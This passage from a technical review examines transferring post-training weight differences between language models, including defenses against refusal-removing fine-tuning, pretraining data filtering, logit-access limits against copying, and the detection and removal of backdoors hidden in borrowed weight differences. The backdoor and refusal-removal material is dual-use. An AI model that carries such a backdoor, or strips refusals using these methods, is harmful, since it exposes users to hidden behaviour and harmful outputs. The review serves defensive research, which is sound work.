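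The researchers also applied seven defenses. Four left the average harm score within 0.04 of the undefended model's on both Llama 3 8B Instruct and Qwen3 8B. Results were better against a much weaker attack that used few training steps and mostly harmless data. After the researchers tuned its settings, a defense called Booster cut Qwen3 8B's harm score under that attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Against a full-strength attack, neither of the two defenses they tuned this way kept the score below 0.82. These defenses may therefore help developers who damage a model's refusals by accident more than they hinder someone determined to remove them. None of the nine attacks added a difference from another model, so the defenses' effect on transfer is unknown.

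Other researchers try to block the addition itself, mainly to stop people from reusing their models without permission. They rely on the fact that a network's weights can be rearranged without changing its behavior. *Model Unmerging* (2025) makes a protected model's weights as different as possible from the original's while preserving its performance, so a difference computed for the original no longer fits. In *Defending Unauthorized Model Merging via Dual-Stage Weight Protection*, Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2025) spread what a model learned in fine-tuning more evenly across its layers as a first step. They report that merging a protected model with others cut the merged model's accuracy by up to 90%, while the protected model lost less than 1.5%.

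Rearranging weights requires control of the whole model, so it can't protect an adapter that a developer releases separately. *Making Models Unmergeable via Scaling-Sensitive Loss Landscape* (2026) builds the protection into fine-tuning, so it also protects adapters. Any such method would also block useful transfers like chat vectors. Because a protected model still works normally, an attacker can presumably retrain it.

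### Removing dangerous material before pretraining

A model can't reveal what it never learned, even if it doesn't refuse to answer. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They removed documents about biology that could have military or terrorist uses, and measured the effect using harmless test questions as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. Their strictest filter, a list of keywords, removed 8% to 9% of documents. Another version removed fewer by passing some of the flagged documents to a small classifier, which used less than 1% of the computing needed for training. Filtering did not measurably reduce the models' general abilities.

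The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material by training them for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. The models resisted more than ten times as long as models with the best post-training defenses. Fine-tuning on harmless data didn't restore the knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a post-training defense that disrupts a model's internal activity on chosen topics.

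Ten thousand steps is not many for a determined attacker. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone equipped to run 100 steps could run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect good training data to be harder to get than compute, and note that the family of datasets and tests they used cost over $200,000 to create.

Filtering whole documents also throws away harmless text. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) instead removed individual tokens, using medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. When they removed whole documents, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. The effect grew with model size, which is encouraging because the most capable models pose the most risk. The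 filtered models were also easier to train to refuse medical questions than unfiltered ones, which addresses the worry that a model must understand a topic to refuse it.

Both studies used models that are small by current standards, and Casper and colleagues cite a test in which filtering was ineffective for gpt-oss. They conclude that filtering works better for whole fields of science than for niche topics, and that it is still unclear how to filter subjects such as hacking, where attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge.

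Filtering also doesn't protect refusals. O'Brien and colleagues found that models another project had trained on data filtered for toxic text did not consistently resist harmful fine-tuning any better. They suggest that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a small part of the training data, but not for general tendencies such as a willingness to comply. Filtering can't stop a model from using facts in the prompt either. Their own filtered models did well on the biology questions when given a passage containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking largely prevented this, but no combination of defenses withstood both retraining and supplied passages.

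These limits matter less for the misuse described here, because a difference that only weakens refusals would make a filtered model more likely to answer without giving it the knowledge it lacks. This is a reasonable expectation, but neither study tested its models against transferred differences.

### Restricting token probabilities

Companies that run their own models can choose how much of each prediction to reveal. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access*, note that services typically return scores for only the top 5 or 20 tokens. Hiding the rest leaves outsiders uncertain. If a service shows the K highest logits, the largest share of probability that the hidden tokens could hold is

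U = M exp(τ) / (Z + M exp(τ))

where M is the number of hidden tokens, τ is the lowest logit shown and Z is the sum of the exponentials of those shown. Take a vocabulary of three tokens with logits of 2, 1 and 0, and suppose the service shows the first two. Then Z is 7.39 + 2.72 = 10.11, and the hidden token's exponential can be at most 2.72. U is therefore 2.72/12.83, or 21%, while the token's true probability is 9%.

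When the researchers revealed the top 20 logits of a Qwen3 model with a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens, U averaged 91%. This overstates the usual protection, because many services return log probabilities instead of raw logits. A user can convert these to probabilities and subtract their sum from 1 to find exactly how much probability is hidden, which averaged only 18% in the same test.

Nie and colleagues also measured how well such limits prevent copying. They fine-tuned Qwen3 0.6B on arithmetic, which raised its GSM8K score from 4.0% to 44.6%, and then trained copies of the original model on the tuned model's outputs. Copies trained on only the top token scores recovered 12% of the gain, those trained on all the token scores recovered 56%, and those trained on the written answers recovered 96%. A service has to return text to be useful, so limiting probabilities can't prevent this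 last kind of copying. According to *Caliber* (2026), Anthropic has reported that coordinated campaigns to reproduce Claude's abilities used about 24,000 accounts and more than 16 million interactions.

Limits on which token probabilities a service reveals probably do more to stop outsiders from steering its model with a logit shift, since such limits restricted Liu and colleagues' test of proxy-tuning on GPT-3.5 to multiple-choice questions. But some services let customers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens through a setting called logit bias, which can also expose probabilities outside the top few. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) notes that dropping the setting closes this gap but removes a useful feature, and that some services have done so.

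*Caliber* proposes adding noise to the scores instead of giving full access to them or withholding them. The operator decides how much usefulness to give up, and the method calculates how much noise that allows for each model. The noise lowers the quality of copies trained on the scores, but it also makes the scores less useful to honest customers, who may rely on them to judge how confident the model is.

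### Hidden behavior in a borrowed difference

A backdoor is a behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as a rare word. *From Parameters to Feature Space* (2026) describes the weight difference of a backdoored donor as a sum:

Δ = Δ_clean + Δ_backdoor

If a difference Δ contains a backdoor component Δ_backdoor, adding αΔ to a recipient also adds αΔ_backdoor. Ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal the backdoor because they don't contain its trigger. *Backdoor Vectors* (2025) points out that people who merge models usually trust their sources, although researchers have shown that a difference from a third party can insert hidden functions into the merged model.

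Unwanted behavior can also be accidental, like the Chinese text that appeared in ABEJA's Japanese model. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) analyzed the weight differences of several popular chat models and found signs of behaviors that the developers had apparently not documented. Qwen2.5 7B used emoji in half of its answers to 50 suitable prompts, compared with 6% for Llama 3.1 8B. Someone who transfers Qwen's post-training to improve a model's mathematics might also transfer its tendency to use emoji.

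### Inspecting and cleaning a difference

Looking for a backdoor is safest before running the model. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) examined LoRA adapters, which people share widely online. They reasoned that a simple rule linking a trigger to a response should concentrate the weight change in a few directions. They calculated 20 numbers describing the size and concentration of the change in one layer of each adapter, and trained a simple classifier on 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters. The classifier correctly identified all 50 new clean adapters and all 50 new backdoored ones for each of three model families.

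The detector raised no false alarms on 50 clean adapters, but its true false alarm rate could still be as high as about 6%, which would mean hundreds of false alarms on a site with 10,000 adapters. The test also used the same two kinds of trigger as the training set and assumed an attacker who wasn't trying to evade the detector. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) also reports perfect separation of clean and backdoored adapters, but based on the overall size of the weight changes, which was among the least informative measures for Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues. The signs of a backdoor may therefore depend on how each team trained its adapters or which layers it measured, and a detector could miss backdoors made differently.

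Zhong and Raghunathan's method, WeightWatch, monitors the model in use. It applies singular value decomposition to the weight difference and takes the 20 strongest directions from each of two weight matrices per layer. While the model handles ordinary requests, WeightWatch records the highest and lowest similarity between the model's activations and each direction. It then flags any later input that produces a similarity outside the recorded range. After n ordinary inputs, the next one has about a 2/n chance of setting a new high or low in any one direction. With t directions, the false alarm rate is therefore at most about 2t/n, which falls as n grows.

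In eight of nine backdoor setups, WeightWatch flagged at least 93% of the responses to triggered inputs, with false alarms below 1%. In the ninth, it flagged only 67%, probably because the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", were common in the ordinary requests. A user can also search past traffic for the inputs that produced the most extreme values, but this can't find a backdoor whose trigger doesn't appear in that traffic.

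*Plato's Form* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes ProtoPurify, a method for removing backdoors. The researchers train pairs of models on the same data, one with a backdoor and one without, and subtract the clean model's weights from the backdoored model's. They average these differences to get a prototype of what backdoors have in common. The method then splits a suspect model's weight difference into components and shrinks those that most resemble the prototype, leaving the lower layers alone. Subtracting the clean model's weights is essential because the prototype otherwise captures ordinary learning as well. When the researchers skipped this step, accuracy on one task fell to 6%.

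On three attacks against chat versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, ProtoPurify cut the success rate from 60–100% to 6–9%. The rate stayed above 10% in 24 of the 40 classification tests, and was 33% in one, although the abstract gives "below 10%" as the general result. The method held up fairly well when attackers strengthened their backdoors in anticipation of the defense, with average attack success rates of 9% and 11% on two tasks.

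ProtoPurify is less reliable for detecting whether a model has a backdoor. Its average warning signal was 0.54 for models with one type of backdoor, inserted through the training data, and 0.49 for clean models, a difference well within normal variation. Backdoors written directly into the weights were much easier to detect, with a signal of 2.11. A cautious user could clean every borrowed difference without diagnosing it first. Cleaning requires the donor's base model and a set of prototypes for the same architecture, but then takes only 5 to 10 minutes per model. Cleaning models that had no backdoor lowered their accuracy by 1.6 and 2.6 points on two tasks.

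## Measuring how much of the post-training effect has moved

A model can score well after a transfer for reasons that have little to do with the transfer. Four comparisons help to rule these out. Testing the recipient with a good prompt before the transfer shows whether it already had the ability. Testing the donor's post-trained model alone shows whether the recipient adds anything, since a user could run that model instead. Testing the recipient's own post-trained version shows how much improvement was available. Applying a random difference of the same size shows whether the direction of the change mattered.

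### The share of the gap for Llama 3.1 8B

Meta's releases made most of these comparisons possible for the Llama 3.0 difference that Lin and colleagues added to the Llama 3.1 8B base model. On IFEval, where the base model scored 36.4% and Llama 3.1 Instruct 80.5%, the share of the gap recovered is

(83.3 − 36.4) / (80.5 − 36.4) = 46.9 / 44.1 = 106%

The table repeats the calculation for all six tests. The last column gives the donor's gain, which is how much the same post-training improved Llama 3.0. Gains are in points.

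| Test | Gain from transfer | Gain from own post-training | Share of gap recovered | Donor's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 10.7 | 9.4 | 114% | 9.2 |
| IFEval | 46.9 | 44.1 | 106% | 42.1 |
| ARC Challenge | 3.7 | 4.6 | 80% | 2.7 |
| GSM8K | 23.2 | 29.9 | 78% | 25.5 |
| MATH | 10.6 | 31.0 | 34% | 11.5 |
| MMLU | −1.7 | 6.1 | −28% | −1.8 |

On both MATH and MMLU, the recipient's score changed by almost the same amount as the donor's had, although the shares look like failed transfers. The recipient's MATH score ended close to the donor's 28.8% because the older post-training had little more mathematical improvement to transfer. The same post-training had slightly lowered the donor's MMLU score, and that loss transferred too.

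A low share can therefore come from a weak donor or a poor transfer, and the donor's scores help distinguish the two. In the diffusion experiments by Qin, Abdelraheem and colleagues, Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion 3B also recovered only 34% of the gap on MATH-500. A weak donor cannot explain that result, because the donor scored 83.0%, far above the recipient's 52.6%.

Averages of shares also need care. For Llama, the mean of the six shares is 64%, but dividing the total gain by the total gap gives 75%. The mean weights all six shares equally, although shares from small gaps are noisier. A 3-point error in the recipient's final score would move the GPQA share by 32 percentage points but the IFEval share by only 7. Errors of that size are realistic, since *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (Altaf, 2026) reports intervals of about ±3 points on a 198-question version of GPQA.

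The formula does not work when the recipient's own post-training did not help. Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion scored 35.4% on GPQA both before and after its own post-training, so the formula would divide by zero. On the programming test MBPP+, Dream 7B scored 59.3% before post-training, 57.1% after its own post-training, and 62.7% with the transfer instead. The formula gives a share of −155% for this successful transfer, so researchers should publish the raw scores alongside the shares.

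The share can exceed 100% because the recipient's own post-training may not be at its best strength. Altaf shrank Qwen3 0.6B's post-training difference to about three-quarters of its size, and GSM8K accuracy rose from 62.3% to 65.8%. A similar edit lowered GPQA accuracy by 3 points, though that could be chance. If researchers tune the strength of a transferred difference but leave the reference model at a strength of 1, they bias the comparison toward the transfer.

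### Answer format and prompting

The formatting problem that probably lowered the Llama 3.1 70B base model's GSM8K score also appears in Cao and colleagues' other results. The Llama 3 70B base model scored 4.4% on GSM8K, while its Instruct version scored 93.3%. The 8B base models scored 5.1% and 6.3% on GPQA, where guessing among the four options would give 25%.

When formatting makes the base model's score too low, the share of the gap moves toward 100%, because the same number of missing points is added to both the gain and the gap. This probably affected the MATH results for Llama 3.1 8B. Cao and colleagues measured 11.3% for the base model and Lin and colleagues measured 19.3%, although the two studies agreed to within about a point on the recycled model and on Llama 3.1 Instruct. The share is 46% with Cao and colleagues' scores and 34% with Lin and colleagues'.

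Showing the base model a few worked examples in the prompt reduces the problem. With eight examples, Altaf's Qwen3 0.6B base model scored 59.5% on GSM8K, compared with 64.5% for the post-trained version. If a transfer raised this base model's score from near zero to 60% without examples, it would have done little more than a prompt can. The transfer might still be useful, since the user would no longer need the examples.

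Lin and colleagues gave the Llama models eight examples for GSM8K and four for MATH, but none for GPQA, MMLU or IFEval. The 23-point gain on GSM8K is therefore better evidence of improved problem solving than the 11-point gain on GPQA, where the base model scored below chance. Altaf reports the share of responses that contained a final answer, which helps separate wrong answers from missing ones.

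### Random differences and stricter controls

Altaf added a random change to each weight matrix of the Qwen3 0.6B base model, equal in size to the real post-training difference in that matrix. GSM8K accuracy fell from 59.5% to between 4% and 6%. It fell that far even when the random change had the same singular values as the real difference, so that its strength was spread over its directions in the same way. The direction of the real difference clearly matters. But this is an easy test to pass, because almost any difference that leaves the model working will score higher than one that ruins it.

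Random changes can also be too weak for a fair comparison. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) points out that later layers may barely respond to a random direction in a model's activations. For their control, the researchers instead used differences between pairs of the model's activations on ordinary chat text, because these differences are more likely to lie in directions that the model uses.

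Not every random change is harmful. *Recoverable but Not Stationary* (2026) cites an argument that a well-pretrained model is surrounded by many directions that improve task performance, and that random sampling can find them. A careful study would therefore test several random differences and tune their strength the same way it tunes the strength of the real difference.

If a method includes a training step, its control needs that step too. *Lightweight Reasoning Transfer via Chain-of-Thought Vector Projection* (2026) takes a vector from a teacher model and trains a projector to translate it for a smaller student. The student scored 59.1% on MATH with the teacher's vector and 42.6% with a random vector of the same length and its own trained projector, so the teacher's vector accounts for about 16.5 points. On HumanEval, the teacher's vector led by 7 points, or at most 11 problems.

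A stricter control uses a difference produced by training on similar text that doesn't teach the effect being measured. Altaf trained a 0.5B Qwen model with DPO on pairs of answers, then trained a second copy after swapping the better and worse answers in a random half of the pairs. On new pairs, the first model preferred the better answer 65% of the time and the second 51%, which is about chance. But the two weight differences were the same size, and their main directions overlapped almost as much as those from two runs on the unswapped pairs.

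Altaf did not add these differences to another model, but doing so would be a good test of a transfer. If both improved the recipient equally, the improvement could not have come from the preferences. Training on Wikipedia or code for the same number of tokens would be a similar control for instruction tuning.

### A regression that explains 99% of the variance

Cao and colleagues tried to measure the efficiency of transfer directly. They predicted the score of each combined model by adding the donor's gain to the new base model's score:

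predicted score = new base + (old post-trained − old base)

The researchers compared predicted and actual scores on more than 500 measures for each model size. The predictions explained over 99% of the variance, with a coefficient of 0.98. They interpret the coefficient as the efficiency of transfer, which would mean that about 2% of the effect was lost.

Much of this fit could come from some tests being easier than others. Suppose a model scores 20%, 50% and 90% on three tests, and a formula's predictions are off by 5 points on each. The formula still explains 97% of the variance, because 5 points is small compared with the differences between the tests. But an error of 5 points could be as large as the whole benefit of a transfer.

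The published 70B scores allow a more direct check of the formula, which is off by an average of 5.8 points on the eleven tests with base scores. On API-Bank, which tests calling outside software, it predicts 60.6%, but the combined model scored 82.9%. Simply predicting that the combined model will score the same as the old Instruct model is off by only 1.2 points on average and explains 99% of the variance across the eleven tests, compared with 72% for the formula. The formula probably does worse because it uses the base models' scores, which formatting failures made erratic.

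The 72% is far below the figure Cao and colleagues report. Their 500 measures cover more than these eleven averages, and they may also have calculated the variance differently. If the regression line has to pass through zero, software often measures variance from zero instead of from the average score. With that method, the formula explains 98.8% of the variance for the same eleven tests, despite the 22-point error on API-Bank.

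The simpler prediction's success is still good evidence that the old post-training transferred almost completely. But the coefficient doesn't measure how much of a new model's potential improvement the transfer delivers, because a combined model that only reproduced the old Instruct model would also have a coefficient close to 1. A better analysis would compare the recipient's gains with the donor's, using suitably prompted base models with clearly different abilities.

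### Model judges

Many reported gains in chat quality depend on another model's judgment. Mitchell and colleagues checked their judge, GPT-4, by having people look for factual errors in 100 answers from Falcon 40B Instruct. The human raters and GPT-4 agreed 61% of the time on whether an answer contained any error. Because GPT-4 found errors in about half the answers, chance would give 50% agreement.

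The researchers then examined 30 of the disagreements more carefully and sided with GPT-4 in 77% of them, with a standard error of 7.8 points. If GPT-4 and the human raters were right whenever they agreed, GPT-4 was right about roughly 91 of the 100 answers and the raters about 70. Both figures are upper limits, since GPT-4 and the raters could have missed the same errors. The check supports using GPT-4 to look for factual errors, but it did not cover helpfulness.

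A judge's consistent preferences matter more than its random mistakes, which average out over a large enough test. For example, a preference for long answers can skew the comparison, because transferring post-training often changes answer length. The judge can also be one of the models being compared. Cao and colleagues had Llama 3.1 70B Instruct grade answers, including its own, about the invented character Dr. Fantasy. Having the source document made grading easier, but some answers still required judgment. For example, one combined model gave the title of the character's dissertation as "The Neural Correlates of Imagination and Creativity", but the title in the document ends at "Imagination".

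Using several models as judges can show whether a result depends on one model's preferences. Minder and colleagues repeated their grading with models from three developers and found no credible difference between the judges. The judges could still share a preference that people do not have, so a study should also compare a sample of their judgments with careful human ones.

### Thin safety testing

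Neither Lin and colleagues nor Cao and colleagues tested whether the recycled Llama models still refused harmful requests. In their main tests of diffusion models, Qin, Abdelraheem and colleagues measured abilities such as mathematics, programming and instruction following. High scores on these tests are weak evidence that a model will refuse harmful requests, which is one of the main purposes of post-training.

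The share of the gap recovered can also make a safety result look better than it is. Suppose a base model answers 70% of harmful requests, its own post-trained version answers 2%, and the model with the transferred difference answers 10%. The transfer recovers 88% of the gap, but the model answers harmful requests five times as often as the post-trained version. For safety, the remaining rate of harmful answers is more informative than the share recovered.

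### Narrow fine-tunes as stand-ins for chat training

Researchers often study transfer using models fine-tuned on a single subject, because this takes less computing than full post-training. Minder and colleagues give a reason to be cautious about generalizing from such models. They examined 33 narrowly fine-tuned models, including some trained on false facts about baking or on risky financial advice. They ran each model on unrelated web text before and after fine-tuning, and averaged the difference in activations over the first five tokens.

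When the researchers added this average to a model's activations during ordinary chat, the model wrote text resembling its training data. An AI agent given these clues and allowed five questions to the models identified the broad purpose of the training in 91% of cases, compared with 39% for an agent given 50 questions but no clues. Ordinary chat training left little or no detectable trace.

The researchers suggest that when every training example shares a subject, the model can reduce its loss by always making that subject more likely. Mixing in ordinary text made the traces much weaker, even at one part ordinary text to ten parts narrow data.

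A weight difference from narrow training may therefore push a model toward the training subject whatever the prompt, and this effect could transfer easily to a related model. Chat training has to teach different responses to different requests, which may be harder to transfer. Minder and colleagues did not test transfers between models, so this is only a possible explanation for some successes with narrow training. A researcher could check it by giving the recipient unrelated prompts and seeing whether the donor's training subject appears in the answers. This explanation is less likely to apply to the Llama experiments because they transferred Meta's complete post-training.

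## What successful transfer shows about the structure of post-training

A successful transfer can suggest that post-training adds a small, separate part to a model that already has the abilities it needs. This view combines four claims, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Portable: the difference has the same effect in another model | The recipient gains about as much as the donor did, and much more than from a control difference | The effect shrinks or reverses in some recipients |
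| Modular: the difference leaves other abilities alone | The intended skill changes while unrelated skills and habits stay the same | Unrelated skills change too |
| Low-dimensional: a few numbers can describe the difference | Training that can adjust only a few numbers has the same effects | Each further direction adds behavior that the others lack |
| Elicited: the base model already had the ability | A short prompt, more attempts or a tiny change brings it out | The model needs a lot of new information |

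An effect can pass one of these tests and fail another. Liu, Han and colleagues used a small model's logit shift to improve GPT-3.5's answers about recent news. The effect was portable, but the events happened after GPT-3.5's training data ended, so information about them could not already have been in the model. Raising the logit of "No" by 10 in every context is a one-number change, but it would affect almost every answer, so it is far from modular.

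### Any two checkpoints define a line

A transfer that works, or a score that rises smoothly between strengths of 0 and 1, is no evidence that post-training is low-dimensional. Suppose post-training moves a model 3 units toward refusing harmful requests, 1 unit toward politeness and 2 units toward better arithmetic. The difference is (3, 1, 2). At a strength of 0.5 it gives (1.5, 0.5, 1), and at a strength of 2 it gives (6, 2, 4). These points all lie on one line, although the three changes are independent. The same would be true of three thousand independent changes, so varying only the strength can't show how many the difference contains.

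Several checkpoints from one run are more informative than two, because they can show whether the weights changed direction during training. The rank-1 extrapolation by Wei, Zhu and colleagues worked because reinforcement learning kept moving most weight matrices in nearly the same direction. But that describes the path of a single run, not how many directions are needed to produce the effect. Researchers can only find that out by removing parts of the weight difference or limiting what training can change.

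### Small files and low rank

Deleting most of a weight difference's entries (pruning) or storing them coarsely (quantizing) doesn't test its rank, which is the number of directions singular value decomposition needs to rebuild it exactly. A low-rank difference takes little storage, but so do many high-rank ones. For example, a 1,000-by-1,000 table with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere has only 1,000 nonzero entries out of a million, yet its rank is 1,000. A table of the same size filled with random plus and minus ones needs one bit per entry instead of the usual 16, and its rank is almost certainly 1,000 too. A table filled with ones has rank 1, even though none of its entries are zero.

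In 2024, Tang and colleagues compared the main ways of compressing a weight difference, using models such as Llama 3 8B Instruct. One method, DARE, deletes a random 90% of the weight changes and multiplies the rest by 10. Over billions of weights, the first-order effects on the loss from the deletions and enlargements nearly cancel, and the model performs about as well as before. Accuracy fell somewhat when they stored only the sign of each change and one average size for the whole matrix. It also fell when they kept only the directions with the largest singular values, which should have been among the safest edits if the difference were really low-rank.

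The researchers also multiplied a random group of weight changes by a factor and adjusted the others to compensate. The model still did well when the factor was negative, which reversed every change in the group. But when they chose the group by whether each change pushed the loss up or down, GSM8K accuracy fell from about 76% to 27% or less. They conclude that the combined effect of all the changes matters more than any individual weight.

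Randomly deleting entries also changes the direction of the weight difference. If a fraction p of the entries is deleted and the rest are scaled up to compensate, the cosine similarity to the original difference is about √(1 − p). After 90% deletion the similarity is only about 0.32, yet the two differences have nearly the same effect on the model. This makes it less surprising that Qin, Abdelraheem and colleagues found similar internal effects from nearly perpendicular weight differences in diffusion models.

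Later compression methods use the differences in size among singular values without assuming that the directions with small values are useless. *Delta-CoMe* (2024) assigns more bits to directions with larger singular values. According to the survey *Mixed-Precision Quantization for Language Models* (2025), one Delta-CoMe setting uses 8, 3 and 2 bits for directions with successively smaller singular values.

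Kuyumdzhiev and Cholakov (2025), in *Per-Axis Weight Deltas for Frequent Model Updates*, stored the sign of each weight change plus one scale for each row or column of the weight matrix. For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the file was 5.2 times smaller than the full model, and the average score on five tests was 70.2%, compared with 69.3% without compression. However, the tests were multiple-choice questions about science and common sense, and did not cover conversation, refusals or mathematics. The paper also gives no scores for the base models. If the base model does about as well on these questions, the result is weak evidence of how much of the post-training survived. The method stores a sign for every entry in the matrix, so it gives no reason to think the difference has low rank.

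Reinforcement learning can produce weight differences that are mostly zeros but have a high rank. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared public checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, in which they included DPO. Between 68.5% and 96% of the weights had not changed, but in the models for which they measured rank, the differences had over 99% of the maximum possible rank. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% of the weights unchanged.

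Both measurements need care. Developers usually store these weights in a 16-bit format, bf16, in which neighboring values near 0.02 are about 0.0001 apart, so changes much smaller than that are lost. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) found that most changes that appeared to be zero were nonzero at higher precision. But the updates also kept landing in the same places across runs and datasets, which limited precision alone doesn't explain. *GRRR* (2026) points out that counting rank is similarly unreliable, because tiny changes can push many near-zero singular values past the cutoff for being counted.

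A steadier measure is the stable rank:

stable rank = Σᵢ σᵢ² / σ₁²

where σ₁ is the largest singular value. A table with one singular value of 10 and a hundred of 1 has a rank of 101 but a stable rank of only 2. For one supervised update, to a model called MiMo, *GRRR* reports a stable rank of 382. The largest direction therefore held only about 0.3% of the update's squared size.

### One direction per table, or thirteen numbers

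The best evidence that post-training changes are low-dimensional comes from reinforcement learning on mathematics. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (Cai, Cao and colleagues, 2025) took the difference between the weights before and after training, kept only its largest singular direction in each weight matrix, and scaled that direction up to the size of the full difference. The resulting models reached about 99% of the fully trained models' accuracy on reasoning tests. Differences from supervised fine-tuning and distillation needed many more directions.

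The abstract describes the result as over 99% of the performance gains, but the paper's measure is a ratio of accuracies. If a base model scored 60% and the trained model 80%, a ratio of 99% would mean a score of 79.2%, or 96% of the gain. That is still a very good result. But changing even one direction in every weight matrix involves many numbers. For Llama 3 8B, a rank-1 LoRA update, the smallest ordinary kind, contains about 3 million.

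The edit also weakens some abilities that reasoning tests do not measure. *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (Ye, Dang and colleagues, 2026) applied it to five public models. In the four models whose developers had used only reinforcement learning, scores fell by about 4 points on SafetyBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about safety, and by about 3 points on MMLU. IFEval scores fell by 4 to 7 points in three of these models and rose by 3 in the other. The fifth model's training included supervised stages, and its SafetyBench score rose from 45% to 66%, perhaps because the edit removed damage from those stages.

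Ye and colleagues conclude that the discarded directions preserve general abilities, but enlarging the largest direction could also have caused the drop in those abilities. It contains little of the weight difference. If it held 4% of the squared size, restoring the full size would multiply it by five. One of the models appears to have started from Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, which scored 78.3% on SafetyBench. The trained version scored 77.4%, and the version with one enlarged direction scored 73.2%. Dropping the other directions without enlarging the first would have left the model closer to its starting point, so the enlarged direction probably did some damage. Under either explanation, one direction per table can reproduce the gain in mathematics without reproducing the rest of the trained model's behavior.

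Restricting training from the start is a stricter test, because the model cannot change in any other way. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, used the update

W′ = W + UΣ(Σᵢ vᵢPᵢ)Vᵀ

Here U and V contain the main directions of the pretrained table W, Σ contains their sizes, and the Pᵢ are small, fixed random tables. Training adjusts only the numbers vᵢ, which many tables can share. Reinforcement learning with 13 such numbers (26 bytes) raised Qwen2.5 7B Instruct's GSM8K score from 76% to 91%, while supervised fine-tuning with the same 13 numbers reached only 83%. The researchers suggest that a model learning from rewards only has to learn what separates right answers from wrong ones, whereas a model imitating written solutions also has to store details of their wording.

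The 15-point gain probably comes partly from prompting or answer format. In the paper's larger comparison, which takes its starting scores from an earlier project, the same model starts at 88.2% on GSM8K and reaches 91.7% when all its weights are trained. The average over six mathematics tests is more convincing. Training all 7.6 billion weights raised it from 40.3% to 55.2%. Training 13 numbers recovered 66% of that gain, and training 196 recovered 87%. For Qwen2.5-Math 7B, training 196 numbers recovered 29% of the gain, and training 392 recovered 70%.

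These results are strong evidence that much of the improvement from a short run of reinforcement learning on mathematics is low-dimensional. They don't generalize easily to post-training as a whole, because the main experiments tested only mathematics and started with models that had already been post-trained.

### How much the base model already had

Nobody could fit the rules of arithmetic into 26 bytes, so the training must have used abilities that Qwen already had. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, turn this reasoning into a definition. For a task T, a target score δ and a model with weights θ,

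C(T, δ | θ) = length of the shortest program that reaches δ using θ

The program can include a prompt, training examples or weight changes, all of which count toward its length. The shorter the program, the more of the ability was already in the model. Nobody can compute the shortest program, so the researchers compress prompts, examples and adapters to find short ones, which gives an upper limit on the minimum length.

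For some tasks, a 151-kilobyte program was enough to adapt a model to a strong score. But the pretrained checkpoints of SmolLM3 3B and Olmo 3 7B typically needed programs of megabytes to gigabytes to reach their best scores. The post-trained checkpoints reached the same scores with programs several orders of magnitude shorter. Whether a base model "already had" an ability is therefore a matter of degree, and the researchers decline to set a cutoff. Their results fit the elicitation view well for moderately good scores and less well for the best ones.

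Another approach is to rebuild a reasoning model's behavior from parts found in its base model. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) sorted the sentences in a reasoning model's answers into 5 to 15 kinds by the model's internal activity. The kinds correspond to steps such as checking a result or setting a smaller goal. For each kind, they trained a steering vector that pushes the base model toward that step.

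A hybrid then combines the two models. The base model writes the answer while the reasoning model processes the same text. Whenever the two predict different next tokens, the reasoning model's activations determine which kind of step is due, and the hybrid adds the matching vector to the base model's activations. A small trained network sets the vector's strength. If the hybrid does well, the base model could already perform the steps and mainly lacked the ability to select them at the right time.

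The table gives some of the MATH-500 results as percentages. ORZ stands for Open-Reasoner-Zero, a family of models trained by reinforcement learning directly from Qwen2.5 base models.

| Reasoning model | Training | Base model | Hybrid | Reasoning model alone | Share of gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORZ 1.5B | Reinforcement learning | 39.1 | 55.2 | 58.6 | 83% |
| ORZ 7B | Reinforcement learning | 63.9 | 75.7 | 87.6 | 50% |
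| ORZ 32B | Reinforcement learning | 61.1 | 81.8 | 95.8 | 60% |
| R1-Distill 1.5B | Distillation | 66.5 | 68.1 | 93.4 | 6% |
| R1-Distill 32B | Distillation | 61.0 | 66.4 | 97.5 | 15% |
| QwQ 32B | Both | 60.9 | 66.3 | 98.3 | 14% |

On three mathematics tests, the hybrids recovered about 76% of the gap for the four models trained by reinforcement learning. The paper reports 11% for distilled models, but this matches its detailed results only if QwQ is included, and the four purely distilled models average 8%. The 32B comparison is especially useful because all three reasoning models started from the same base model and ended with similar scores.

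Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps it already knows, whereas distillation teaches new steps. Their controls support the claim about reinforcement learning. In two of the reinforcement learning pairs, choosing the kind of step at random cut recovery from about 77% to between 20% and 28%, and replacing the vectors with random ones made the hybrid worse than the base model. The evidence for the claim about distillation is weaker because, as they acknowledge, recovery for distilled models might be low only because their method failed to find suitable vectors.

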